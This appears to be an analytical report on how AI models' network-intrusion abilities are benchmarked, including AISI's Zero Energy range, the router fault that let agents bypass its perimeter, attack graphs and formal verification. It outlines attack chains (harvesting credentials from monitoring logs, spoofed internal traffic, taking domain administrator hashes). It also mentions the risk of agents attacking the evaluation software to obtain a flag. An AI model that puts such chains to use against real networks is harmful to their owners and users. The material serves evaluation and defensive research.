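The zeros on MHBench occurred because the defenders of the 30-machine network set its firewalls to reject all incoming traffic by default. This made every server unreachable, so the attacker had no usable path. A real company could not do this, because its staff and customers need the servers. The researchers counted only the flags that the attacker captured, so a defender was not penalised for shutting down the business. These runs therefore show little about how well Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a defended network that is still in use.

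They also tested hardening more than active defence. On the six-machine network, the central defender locked down every machine within three minutes. Without a defender, the attacker had needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag, so the defender did not have to recognise or respond to an intruder.

The chokepoint results are more informative about attack paths. On the small network, the defender secured one web server within five minutes, and the attacker went through a second server with the same flaw. On the large network, ten web servers shared one flaw, so protecting one left nine ways in. When the defender was on one of the databases, the attacker captured 20 flags, the same number as without any defence. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* still credits this defender with preventing 33% of the captures, because it counts as prevented the ten flags that the attacker had not reached even without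 a defence.

In the company exercise, the two sides had a real contest. The defender changed every account password on the network and blocked the attacker's address. But it left the default passwords on the monitoring system, which had recorded the defender's commands. The attacker logged in there, found an administrator's new password in the recorded commands, and used it to take over the network. The defence roughly tripled the time this took. The fall from 11 machines to 6 is less convincing evidence of the defence's effect, because the 11 come from the better of two undefended sessions, and the other also ended with 6 after some workstations crashed.

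In the military exercise, the attacker gained 16 machines when alone and none when it faced a defender, but this comparison exaggerates the defender's effect because the attacker had far less time in the defended run. Alone, it needed about 48 hours over several sessions, and it gained only three machines in an early session of just over four hours. The researchers stopped the defended run after less than seven hours because the attacker was no longer making progress. The defender did act effectively, noticing the attacker after 32 minutes and shutting it out 16 minutes later.

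A second defended run of the same exercise supports this reading. The researchers replaced the defender with a smaller model, alias2-mini, which put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network. The attacker again took over nothing in 4 hours 39 minutes. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* attributes this mainly to the network's existing strong passwords and limits on login attempts. The attacker had eventually got past the same protections in the undefended sessions.

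The attacker also made the defenders' work easier by scanning and guessing passwords noisily, even though the researchers had told it to be stealthy. They think their results therefore probably overstate how well the defenders would detect an intruder. Three of the researchers work for CYBER RANGES, which has a commercial interest in new uses for its exercises. Still, the method supports the reply to the selection argument, because evaluators can verify a path first and then make the target harder, as long as they check that the defence hasn't removed the path.

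Booz Allen tested models on complete intrusions in what it calls a live, defended network. The models had to gain administrator control over Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and permissions. The firm scored seven stages, from reconnaissance to full control, and tested each model with and without a stolen employee password. It gave the models no tool menu or supporting software. It judged their progress from network traffic, security logs and intrusion-detection sensors, so a model could not gain points by claiming success.

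Four of the 18 models gained full control in at least one setting, and only Claude Mythos did so without a password. About two-thirds of the models reliably got a first foothold from outside. Booz Allen (2026) reports that by late October the index covered 30 models and its new leader, Claude Opus 5, had taken full control in every attempt in both settings. A defended network with a known path can become easy for the best models within weeks.

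It is less clear how much the defence contributed to the difficulty. The firm says its scoring drew on sensors and logs but does not describe anyone responding to them during the attack. It also did not publish a comparison with the same network undefended. It claims that its coordinated measures against AI attackers reduced their success by more than 95%, but The Next Web points out that nobody has independently verified this figure and that the firm launched a product for disrupting such attacks alongside the index. A model's failure on this network also depended on its supporting software. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 15th without any and, according to The Next Web, rivalled Claude Mythos once Booz Allen gave it an attack framework.

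### When real networks are easier

The selection argument assumes that a benchmark's networks otherwise resemble those of real companies. If the benchmark's networks are cleaner or simpler, the bias can shrink or reverse. Companies keep old systems running, forget to close accounts and reuse passwords, while a range may have one planted path and few other mistakes.

The number of alternative paths matters a great deal in a long attack. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each of the six steps in the three-machine network described earlier, it will reach the flag in 53% of runs, because a failure at any step ends the attack. If each step has a second path with the same odds, and success on one is independent of success on the other, the chance of passing each step rises to 99% and the chance of reaching the flag rises to 94%. Real alternatives are rarely independent, since one good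 security product may block both, so the true benefit would be smaller. But testing the agent only on the single-path version could badly underestimate the danger to a company with a messy network.

Some evidence suggests that real systems contain such unplanned weaknesses. AISI had several AI models examine one of its staging environments, a rehearsal system with the same defences as the one in daily use. Every model found something worth patching, which shows that a security-conscious organisation can have flaws that nobody planted for a test. A weakness worth patching may be far from a complete attack path, however, so the experiment does not show that the models could have taken over AISI's systems.

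Even a range built to be hard may be cleaner than the average company's network. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre noted that Zero Energy's simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. Help Net Security adds that the network had no real users and none of the old systems that clutter most companies' networks.

Without users, attacks that depend on a user's action cannot work. In the military exercise with alias2-mini as defender, the attacker sent 21 phishing emails that relied on a known flaw in the webmail program. None worked, partly because no user interacted with them. At a real organisation, one careless employee might have been enough for an attack to succeed. The zero recorded for that run is therefore weaker evidence than it appears of how the attacker would do against an organisation with staff.

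Builders can reverse the bias by discarding easy tasks, and they have good reason to, because a benchmark that every agent solves doesn't help evaluators distinguish strong agents from weak ones. Suppose the builders in the example keep only 10 of their 54 soft networks, along with the 12 medium ones and, on average, half a hard one. The agent's score drops to 52%, below its true rate of 57.5%. But with so few hard networks, evaluators still learn almost nothing about how the agent would fare against the best-defended tenth of companies.

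## What happened when a test network had no planted path?

Zero Energy was a response to a gap that AISI had acknowledged in its own tests. In April 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI said it would build hardened ranges with endpoint detection and real-time incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. It built several harder ranges that year and published the results from the hardest on 1 December.

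Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the range was "solved the first time we used it".

### The network and its builders

The range took five months to design, build and secure. SpecterOps helped build it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on cyber defence, helped review its security architecture.

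The simulated company's corporate, management and research systems each had their own Active Directory forest, a self-contained installation with its own administrators. An attacker who took over the corporate forest therefore didn't automatically control the research forest, where the objective was.

The other controls block familiar shortcuts. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated workstation, so malware on an ordinary office computer is less likely to capture their passwords. The machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, which makes it harder for an intruder to alter or read messages. Staff use single sign-on (one login for several services).

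AISI did not plant a path through these controls. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the objective, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another outlet's summary. Even if that is accurate, the reviewers may still have found parts of a route. For example, they might have known of a weakness in an internal service and accepted it because no outsider should be able to reach that service.

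With no known path, AISI had no solution script to replay. It could check that the machines were running and that the scorer accepted the right answer, but not that an agent could obtain that answer by attacking the network.

### The starting position and the objective

Each agent started on a Kali Linux virtual machine connected to the network but had no account in any of the company's domains. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and, as proof, submit the NT hash of the password for that domain's built-in Administrator account. An NT hash is a scrambled form of a password that Windows stores instead of the password itself. Attackers value it because some Windows login methods accept the hash directly.

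The hash therefore serves as a flag that exists in any such network, so the builders did not have to hide a secret file. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI gave the agents this objective and no hints. AISI also disconnected the range from the internet, so the agents could not look up documentation or download tools.

AISI separately monitored the agents' actions to keep them within the limits of the test. This monitoring also helps evaluators interpret a success on a task that may have no solution, because an agent that found no way through the network might attack the evaluation software to get the hash, and the scorer would still accept it.

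### The results

Help Net Security and Mathur report the following figures from AISI:

| Model | Completed runs that reached the objective | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI considers the problem unrelated to the agent's work and excludes the run. Counting it as a failure would change the result only slightly, to 11 of 12.

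GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in tokens. The five-hour figure in many headlines comes from this run. The median run took almost three times as long and used 73.1 million tokens. The costs are based on OpenAI's public prices and cover only model use.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release. Twelve runs of that length could not run one after another in four days, so AISI must have run several copies of the network at once. The repeated successes show that the models could solve this network reliably, but they are much weaker evidence about hardened networks in general, since all 23 came from a single design.

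The result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, is harder to interpret. Help Net Security reports that Sol failed every run, but not how many runs it had, how large its budget was or how far it got. If AISI stopped Sol after 15 hours, for instance, Sol had less time than GPT-6.2 Astra needed in half of its runs. Sol may have been one step from the hash or still on its starting machine when its runs ended, and AISI could not count completed steps as it did on The Last Ones.

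The gap between the two generations was much smaller on other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with Sol on the company's atomic challenges, which each test a single skill. Sol averaged 94% on network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. It would have been hard to predict from those scores alone that Sol would fail every run on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra would succeed in every completed run.

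The length of the attack may be part of the explanation. An agent with an 85% chance of passing each of 20 consecutive steps would finish about 4% of runs, while an agent that never fails a step would finish all of them. This calculation only illustrates how a moderate difference can become an extreme one, because success rates on separate challenges are not the odds of passing each step on Zero Energy.

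### How the agents worked

AISI's technical report describes the Astra models' work as research. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned from different systems. When they lacked a suitable tool, they built one or repaired an existing one. The work drew on protocol analysis (studying how machines exchange messages), the internal workings of operating systems, and cryptography.

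According to AISI, no earlier range had produced this behaviour, which suggests that the models may be better than their predecessors at solving problems on their own. But the range was different too. A planted path usually consists of weaknesses that the builders already understand. An agent that recognises them has little reason to do original research, so earlier models may have had fewer occasions to show this behaviour on AISI's other ranges.

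Sol's logs could help distinguish the two explanations. If Sol also formed hypotheses and built tools on Zero Energy but did it badly, the range prompted the behaviour and the newer models were better at it. If Sol tried standard attacks until its budget ran out, the behaviour is probably new.

### The fault in the router

AISI designed the range so that agents would start outside the protected part of the network and first have to take over an externally reachable machine. A configuration error in the range's router let the agents send traffic that appeared to come from inside, so they could reach the internal services and the domain controllers (the servers that check logins) without taking over an external machine.

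Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the models had therefore started from "a position of assumed compromise". The phrase comes from security testing, where a company may give testers access to its internal network, on the assumption that a real attacker would eventually get in, and then study how much damage they can do. Such testers often receive an ordinary employee's account as well. The agents on Zero Energy had no account, so they could reach the same servers as an insider but could not log in to them.

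This weakens the claim that the models breached a hardened network from outside. To complete the intended attack, an agent had to get in (probability *e*) and then take over the research domain (probability *t*), so its chance of success was *e* × *t*. The runs are good evidence that *t* was high for both Astra models, but they provide almost no evidence about *e* for the router as designed, because no agent had to get past it. The chance of a full intrusion could therefore be close to 100% or close to zero.

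The second part was still a serious test because the separate forests, the protected traffic and the administrators' workstation remained behind the router, and the agents had no password for any of them. Sol's failures also suggest that the fault did not make the network easy to compromise, if Sol faced the same router. It probably did, since AISI says the correction is for future versions.

The models may also deserve more credit than AISI gives them. AISI treats the extra access as a change in the starting position, but according to the technical report, agents could get that access only by disguising their traffic. If they had to discover that this worked, the discovery was the first step of their attack. Real companies misconfigure routers too, and an intruder who exploits such a mistake has broken in. How much credit the models deserve depends on how hard the fault was to find, which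 the number of successes doesn't measure.

The fault also complicates the statement that the network had no known path, because that statement described the network as designed. If the reviewers had accepted a known weakness in an internal service because outsiders could not reach it, the faulty router would have exposed that weakness to the agents. The complete path would still have been unknown, but the models would have discovered less of it themselves.

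### Why the reviewers missed it

Diario TI reports that AISI's own review failed to detect the fault, but does not say why. One likely reason is that the NCSC reviewed the architecture, the plan of which systems should exist and which may communicate. One wrong setting can make a router depart from a correct plan, and reviewers who study only the plan cannot see that.

A simple test on the finished network might have missed the fault too. If an engineer had tried to connect to an internal server from the agent's machine in the ordinary way, the router might well have refused the connection, and the engineer would have concluded that the barrier worked. The fault involved traffic with a false source address, so to find it, someone had to consider, as an attacker would, how the router would handle such traffic.

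A solvability check would not have been much better. If Zero Energy had contained a planted path through an external machine, the script would have succeeded whether or not the router also let agents bypass it. To confirm that a route is closed, evaluators have to try to use it. That is harder than testing a planned path, because an agent might try a very large number of things.

AISI says it will strengthen the network's isolation in the next version and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. This would let it assess the two parts of the attack separately. If the models succeed only from inside, the router fault was essential to the December result. If they succeed from both positions, the fault mostly saved them time.

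### Other ways in which the test was easier

AISI had also turned off Windows virtualization-based security, including Credential Guard, because it did not work well with nested virtualization, in which one simulated computer runs inside another. Credential Guard keeps login secrets in an isolated part of a machine's memory, where even an intruder who controls the rest of the machine has difficulty reading them. It can block some theft of the login secrets that intruders commonly use to move between machines in Windows networks, but it would not have protected the final hash in the domain controllers' account database.

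The machines had only security patches from before September 2026, so they were at least ten weeks out of date when GPT-6.2 Astra attacked them in November. Companies often take that long to patch, but it is a long delay for a network described as hardened. Somebody may also have published a relevant flaw in the meantime, which a real attacker could have looked up but the agents could not, because they had no internet access.

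The range had no security team, so being noticed had no consequences for the models. In Irregular's atomic challenges on evasion (avoiding detection), GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. The newer model had improved at attacking networks and exploiting flaws, but not at evasion by this measure. A test with a competent security team might therefore have found a smaller difference between the two generations than Zero Energy did.

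Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra's observed capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI found that the same model could compromise a hardened enterprise network, but the two organisations tested different things. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* targets real products. A company network combines many products and settings, and an attacker may get through because of how they fit together, even if each product is sound. Zero Energy also lacked recent patches and Credential Guard, and had a faulty router. AISI uses "hardened" to mean that the network had strong controls, not that it had all the protection available.

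The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines. AISI calls this unusual, because most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins and security. Which way this biases the result is hard to tell, because cloud services would have removed some of the systems that the models attacked and added others that the test did not cover. The effect of the narrow objective is clearer. Recovering an administrator's hash gives an attacker great power over the research domain, but it doesn't show that the agent could then find the valuable research or copy it out unnoticed.

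AISI tested the models without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. This was necessary to measure what the models can do, since a refusal would otherwise have counted as a failure. OpenAI responded that AISI had used a pre-release version, and that the public one has stricter protections and requires extra security vetting for wider access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The success rates therefore do not show what an ordinary customer could achieve with the models.

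### A floor under the models' abilities

AISI says its findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". It argues that better software around the models, larger budgets or a human directing the agent could all improve the results. It also sees the new behaviour as a reason to think the models can do more than it observed.

Both models succeeded in every completed run on this version of Zero Energy, so their success rates could hardly go higher. More resources could still make the attack faster or cheaper, or let the models solve a harder range. The argument for a floor holds for what the models can do on a network like the one they faced. It does not extend to the network AISI meant to build, because a corrected router might have kept them out. It also doesn't set a minimum for the share of real companies the models could break into.

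AISI is also struck by the speed of progress. GPT-6 Astra came out five months after a model first completed The Last Ones, and it solved a much harder range. AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year, but progress was still faster than it predicted, and it sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow. The failed prediction about Zero Energy is good evidence that AISI underestimated how quickly the models would improve or overestimated how hard its range was. The router fault makes the second explanation more plausible. The two ranges also have different designs, so they can't be used to measure a rate of progress.

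### The NCSC's advice

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up. He thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British companies' networks on their own. He bases this partly on the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters. The range alone could not support such an estimate, because it represents one company with an unusually well-maintained network, but the NCSC also knows how many organisations fall short of that standard.

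Diario TI adds that Haigh expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run would fit into a single night, and its median run could start after staff leave on Friday and finish long before they return on Monday. Nobody was trying to stop the agent in these runs, but the times suggest how quickly a company might need to respond.

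Haigh also expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reach comparable abilities during 2027. He relies on AISI's estimate that these models lag four to six months behind the best ones, which would mean January to March, counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so AISI's tests without safeguards may be closer to the conditions that defenders will soon face.

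The NCSC advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It recommends patching vulnerabilities in exposed systems within hours, monitoring continuously, and preparing to isolate and recover affected machines. It also wants companies to disconnect systems from the internet where possible and to protect administrators' accounts. Haigh acknowledged that the advice is old but said it is newly urgent. Much of it addresses what Zero Energy lacked, particularly current patches and people who respond to alarms. Nobody has tested whether these measures would have stopped the Astra models.

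### How the successes changed the meaning of Sol's failures

Sol's zeros alone could have meant either that the network had no path or that it had one Sol could not complete. The Astra models succeeded, so the network had a path.

An example with invented probabilities shows how much this changes. Suppose AISI initially thought it 50% likely that the network had no path, 30% likely that it had a path too difficult for Sol, and 20% likely that it had a path Sol could complete. For simplicity, assume that if Sol could complete a path, it had enough runs to do so at least once.

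| | No path | Path too difficult for Sol | Path that Sol could complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any runs | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After Sol's failures only | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| After the Astra models' successes as well | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If AISI had seen only Sol's failures, it would have become more confident, wrongly, that nobody could get in. It would also have learned little about Sol's ability, since there would have been only a 37.5% chance that Sol failed for lack of ability. The successes showed that getting in was possible, which made Sol's failures evidence that Sol couldn't do it.

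AISI would have reached the same conclusion if it had tested the Astra models first. Their successes would have raised the chance of a path that Sol could complete from 20% to 40%, and Sol's failures would then have reduced it to zero. In practice, the order matters only because evaluators who test the weaker model first may have to wait a long time before they can interpret its failures. AISI expected that wait to last beyond the end of 2026.

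The new interpretation also depends on comparable conditions. The Astra models proved that a path existed on the network they attacked, with their tools and the faulty router. If Sol had a different router, fewer tools or much less time, those differences could still explain its zeros. If the conditions were the same, the zeros show only that Sol could not reliably solve the range within its budget, and it might still do so with a larger one.

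A successful run also leaves a record of what the agent did. AISI could turn one of these records into a solution script and replay it, which would make this version of Zero Energy an ordinary range with a verified path. AISI's planned router repair will partly undo that, because the range will again have no known path from outside. The next time an agent fails from there, AISI will have the same two possible explanations.

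## Can anyone show that a network has no attack path?

AISI could interpret that failure if it had separate evidence about whether the repaired network has an attack path. Failed attacks can't show that no path exists, because nobody can try every attack. Analysts can instead describe the network in a form that a computer can search completely, or prove mathematically that certain software cannot misbehave. Either method can rule out an attack path, but only in the description, and the real network may differ from it.

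### Attack graphs

An attack graph contains every route an intruder could take to an objective in a described network. Jha, Sheyner and Wing note in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* that security teams drew these graphs by hand, which is tedious and error-prone. In *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (2002), Sheyner and colleagues consider hand-drawing impractical for graphs of more than about a hundred nodes.

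Both papers use model checking, which engineers also use to find errors in hardware and software designs. The analyst describes the states the network can be in, including what the intruder controls in each, and the actions that lead from one state to another. The analyst then specifies a safety property, such as "the intruder never reads the customer database", and a program searches for sequences of actions that violate it. Each such sequence is an attack path. If a complete search finds none, the network as described has no attack path.

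*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) took a faster approach based on logical deduction. The program starts from a list of facts: which machines can connect to each other, which programs run on them and with what privileges, and which known weaknesses a scanner has found. It also has 24 rules that describe general methods of attack. Under one rule, an attacker who can reach a program with a suitable flaw can run commands with that program's privileges. MulVAL applies the rules to the facts, adds each conclusion to the list, and continues until nothing new follows. If the attacker's objective is among the conclusions, the described network has an attack path.

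MulVAL is fast because it assumes that an attacker never loses a privilege by gaining another. With 100 possible privileges, it adds at most 100 conclusions, while a model checker may have to check 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of privileges. Once the data had been collected, MulVAL analysed a simulated network of 2,000 machines in 15.8 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. Real defenders can take privileges away from an intruder, but this makes the intruder weaker than the one in the model, so it does not undermine a finding that no attack path exists.

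### A network of four machines

Suppose the company with the web server, file server and database server adds a workstation for its administrator. An analyst lists these facts:

- The web server accepts connections from the internet and can connect to the file server. It also sends status messages to a monitoring program on the workstation.
- The file server and the workstation can both connect to the database server, and each stores a login for it.
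- The workstation runs programs that it loads from the file server.
- The web server and the file server have known flaws that let anyone who can reach them run commands. The scanner found no flaws on the other two machines.

The rules say that an intruder who controls a machine can use its connections and stored logins, and that an intruder who controls the file server can replace the programs the workstation loads. The search then runs as follows:

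1. The intruder exploits the flaw in the web server and controls it.
2. From there, the intruder reaches the file server and exploits its flaw.
3. The login on the file server opens the database, so the intruder reaches the objective.
4. The intruder can also replace a program on the file server, take over the workstation and use the login stored there.

Both routes need the connection from the web server to the file server. The company copies the website's files to the web server and closes that connection. In a second search, the intruder can still take over the web server and send messages to the monitoring program, but no rule allows a further step, so the network as described now has no attack path.

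But suppose the monitoring program has a flaw that nobody has reported. If the analyst adds this single fact, the search finds a route from the web server through the workstation to the database. The machines are the same in both searches, so the real network had this path all along.

If *C*(*F*) is the set of conclusions that follow from the facts *F*, and *F* is part of a longer list *F′*, then *C*(*F*) is part of *C*(*F′*). Adding weaknesses to the list can therefore create attack routes but never remove them. A finding that no route exists holds only relative to the listed facts. Additions cannot overturn a finding that a route exists, but it can still be wrong if a listed fact is false, for instance because the scanner misread a version number.

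The same limit applies to stronger-sounding claims. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* presents a way to find the smallest set of measures that "would guarantee the safety of the system". In the paper's example, closing one connection is enough, but the guarantee fails if the monitoring program turns out to have a flaw.

### How much the list leaves out

Ou and colleagues tested MulVAL on part of a real network with about 700 users. The scanner found four known flaws on the workstations. An attacker could exploit one remotely but needed access to the machine to exploit the other three, which were in the operating system's kernel. After the administrators patched the remote flaw, MulVAL no longer found a violation of their security policy. The result gave them no reason to fix the other three, which would have required restarting the machines. Leaving those flaws unpatched is safe only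 as long as every user is trustworthy and no intruder steals a user's password.

MulVAL also had no rules for flaws that only leak or alter information. It could handle 169 of the 202 Red Hat Linux flaws in the database it used, or 84%. If one of the other 33 exposed an administrator's password, MulVAL would have missed the attack path it created.

Analysts can partly compensate by having MulVAL assume an unknown flaw in each program in turn and check whether the objective becomes reachable. In the four-machine network, this would have exposed the danger in the monitoring program before anyone discovered the actual flaw. On a simulated network with 1,000 machines and 20 kinds of software, testing each flaw alone took 12 seconds and testing all 190 pairs took 273 seconds. Passing both tests is stronger evidence that a network has no attack path than the absence of a known path. But the tests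 cover only the programs analysts list and the effects they model, and they would have missed Zero Energy's router fault if the analysts had entered the router's intended settings as facts.

Recent data suggest that lists of published flaws miss many serious weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Armadin Tests Find 88% of Severe Flaws Outside Vendor Advisories* reports on AI-driven attacks that the security company Armadin ran against its clients' live systems. According to Armadin, vendor advisories and other outside sources would not have identified 88% of the critical and high-severity weaknesses. Of the critical weaknesses these sources would have missed, 67% were in software the clients had written themselves, and 24% came from how clients had set up products they bought. Armadin sells this service and did not disclose how many clients or findings the data cover, so the exact percentage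 deserves little weight. An analyst could add some of the faulty settings to a graph as facts, but only after noticing them.

### BloodHound and Windows domains

In Windows networks, an intruder can often advance without exploiting any software flaw. For example, a help-desk employee may belong to a group that can reset an administrator's password. Patching doesn't stop an intruder from using that permission, because the software is working as intended. BloodHound, a tool from SpecterOps, maps such permissions. It collects data from Active Directory about accounts, groups, computers and current logins, and connects two of them when control of one can lead to control of the other. It then searches for chains of these connections from a chosen starting account to a valuable target.

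When BloodHound finds no attack path between two points in a network, the collected data contain no chain of modeled relationships connecting them. A path may still exist if the data are incomplete or out of date. For example, if an administrator logs in to an ordinary office computer an hour after the data collection, an intruder on that computer may be able to steal the administrator's credentials.

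Whether a tool finds a path also depends on which systems it covers. Help Net Security's *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security* (2026) says that the commercial version, BloodHound Enterprise, gained support for Amazon's cloud and Microsoft's identity system for AI agents in July 2026. If a company's only attack path ran through its Amazon account, the tool could have found no path in June and one in August, even though the network hadn't changed. An unknown flaw in the Windows login software could also open a path that appears in neither a BloodHound graph nor a MulVAL graph.

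### What formal verification adds

Formal verification can rule out flaws that nobody has listed. Researchers write a precise specification of what a program may do, then construct a computer-checked proof that the program stays within it for every input. If the specification forbids the program from writing to certain parts of memory, no input can make it do so.

The best-known example is seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which parts of the computer. seL4's developers proved that its code follows its specification and that, under this specification, one program can read or change another's memory only if the system's configuration permits it. Such a proof justifies leaving a connection between two programs out of an attack graph, even if one of them has many flaws.

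The US military research agency DARPA tested this approach on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their methods on an open-source quadcopter, and that Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter. Professional penetration testers served as a red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

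*DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how the attackers broke into the original quadcopter's camera, overwrote the encryption keys that protected its radio link, and flew it back to their own base. DARPA says the red team could also take over the systems remotely when the project started.

The researchers used seL4 to separate untrusted software on the rebuilt aircraft from the parts that handled flight and communication, but they did not prove that every program was safe. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, a project timeline from the group behind seL4, records that in 2015 the researchers put a Linux system on the quadcopter for the red team to attack. The attackers had the source code, the compiled programs and all the design documents. Lifeboat Foundation's *DARPA perfects hacker-proof computer code*, a reposted press article,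 reports that the attackers had six weeks with Little Bird.

The red team could not break out of the untrusted part. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) reports that hackers might still interrupt the quadcopter's camera over Wi-Fi, but could not reach its flight controls or encryption. At the end of the programme, the red team also failed in an attack on Little Bird while it was flying with two test pilots on board.

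The red team's early success shows that the attackers were competent, which makes their later failure more informative. But the researchers had also redesigned the aircraft to separate its components, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs. DARPA adds that nobody has hacked the system since. That is weak evidence that the helicopter is secure, because few people outside Boeing have had access to it.

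### What the proof assumes

The proofs about seL4 assume that the processor works as described and that the computer starts the kernel correctly. They do not rule out timing attacks, in which a program infers secrets from how long operations take. A proof about a kernel's code also cannot exclude leaks from the hardware. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that let programs infer data they had no permission to read.

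The configuration also has to be right. Little Bird's camera can lock on to a point on the ground and guide the helicopter around it, so in that mode the flight controls must accept positions from the camera system. An intruder who controlled that system might send false positions through a channel the configuration permits. A proof that seL4 blocks every other channel would still hold, but it would not rule out this attack.

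Company networks are much harder to verify than aircraft. Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* reports that SMACCM, the HACMS project that used seL4, cost US$18 million over four and a half years. That paid for far more than one proof, but the project protected only a few carefully separated components. Windows is thousands of times larger than seL4, and nobody has produced a comparable proof for it.

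### Ranking the evidence

The table lists five kinds of evidence that a path is absent, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Routes the reviewers think of | Unusual chains; differences between the plan and the network | Specialists' time |
| Automated graph search | Every route that follows from the listed facts and rules | Unlisted flaws; wrong or outdated facts | Data collection, then seconds or minutes of computing |
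| Long attack by strong people and agents | Routes they could find in the time available | Routes that take more time or skill, or start elsewhere | Under £1,000 in one test with agents; weeks of work for a human team |
| Formal proof | Every violation of the proved property, including through unknown flaws | Faulty hardware; a wrong specification; unverified parts | Millions of dollars and years of work |
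| Physical disconnection | Every attack over the network | Memory sticks, forgotten links and people with access | Little money, but the loss of remote use |

Some direct evidence supports ranking expert review below attacks. In one of AISI's systems, a frontier model found a chain of five steps that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding the chain cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000.

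It is less clear whether graph search or long attacks should rank higher. A graph search can cover millions of combinations that no attacker has time to try, but an attacker can discover flaws that nobody has listed. Long attacks rank higher here because they test the real network, whereas a graph search can miss a path if its description of the network is wrong.

Even a skilled team's failure to break in is evidence only about the routes it tried. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes a red team that took over the part of an organisation's network running the Solaris operating system but lacked the credentials to move on to the Windows part. In a parallel effort, the team got into the Windows part by phishing, found unsecured administrator credentials and took over the whole domain. If it had tried only the Solaris route, the organisation might have concluded that its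 Windows systems were safe.

A failed attack also becomes weaker evidence that no attack path exists as attackers improve. According to Irregular, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in real products that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified. The two models were released only two months apart.

Disconnection ranks above proof because it works whatever software the machines run, but it covers only the links that somebody has cut. Little Bird stores its flight data through a USB port, and the red team built a virus that could enter that way even with the radio switched off. Proof lets the system stay connected and useful. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a flight in February 2017 in which Little Bird completed a routine mission without the safety pilot touching the controls.

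For a realistic Windows network, evaluators can combine the methods that take less work. They can use graph search to find and close the listed routes, then have strong agents and people attack the network from several starting positions. If they need a firmer guarantee for one part, they can disconnect it or put a small verified gateway in front of it. The gateway can block forbidden traffic with near certainty, but the evaluators must still judge whether an intruder could misuse the traffic it allows.

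## How can a task be scored if it may have no solution?

For most realistic networks, evaluators can't establish whether an attack path exists. If they use such networks as open-path tasks, they have to score an agent without knowing how many of the tasks are solvable, so the highest possible score is unknown and may be less than perfect.

### The denominator problem

Suppose a benchmark has 20 open-path tasks and model A solves 6 of them, or 30%. If all 20 are solvable, A failed 14 solvable tasks. If only those 6 are solvable, A did as well as anyone could. The pass rate alone can't distinguish these cases. Broken tasks distort a score in the same way, but evaluators can check for them by replaying a known solution, which open-path tasks don't have.

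An obvious remedy is to count only the tasks that at least one model has solved, since those certainly have a path. But this total grows as evaluators test more models:

| Tasks counted | Number | Model A's score |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 20 | 30% |
| Tasks that any model has solved so far | 10 | 60% |
| The same total after later models solve five more | 15 | 40% |

A's score falls from 60% to 40% although nobody has run A again. If A had been the only model tested, it would have scored 100%.

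The two ways of counting set lower and upper limits on A's ability, because the number of solvable tasks lies between the number that models have solved and the total. Based on the first results, A solves between 30% and 60% of the solvable tasks. With the later models' results included, the range is 30% to 40%. It can only narrow as long as the tasks stay the same.

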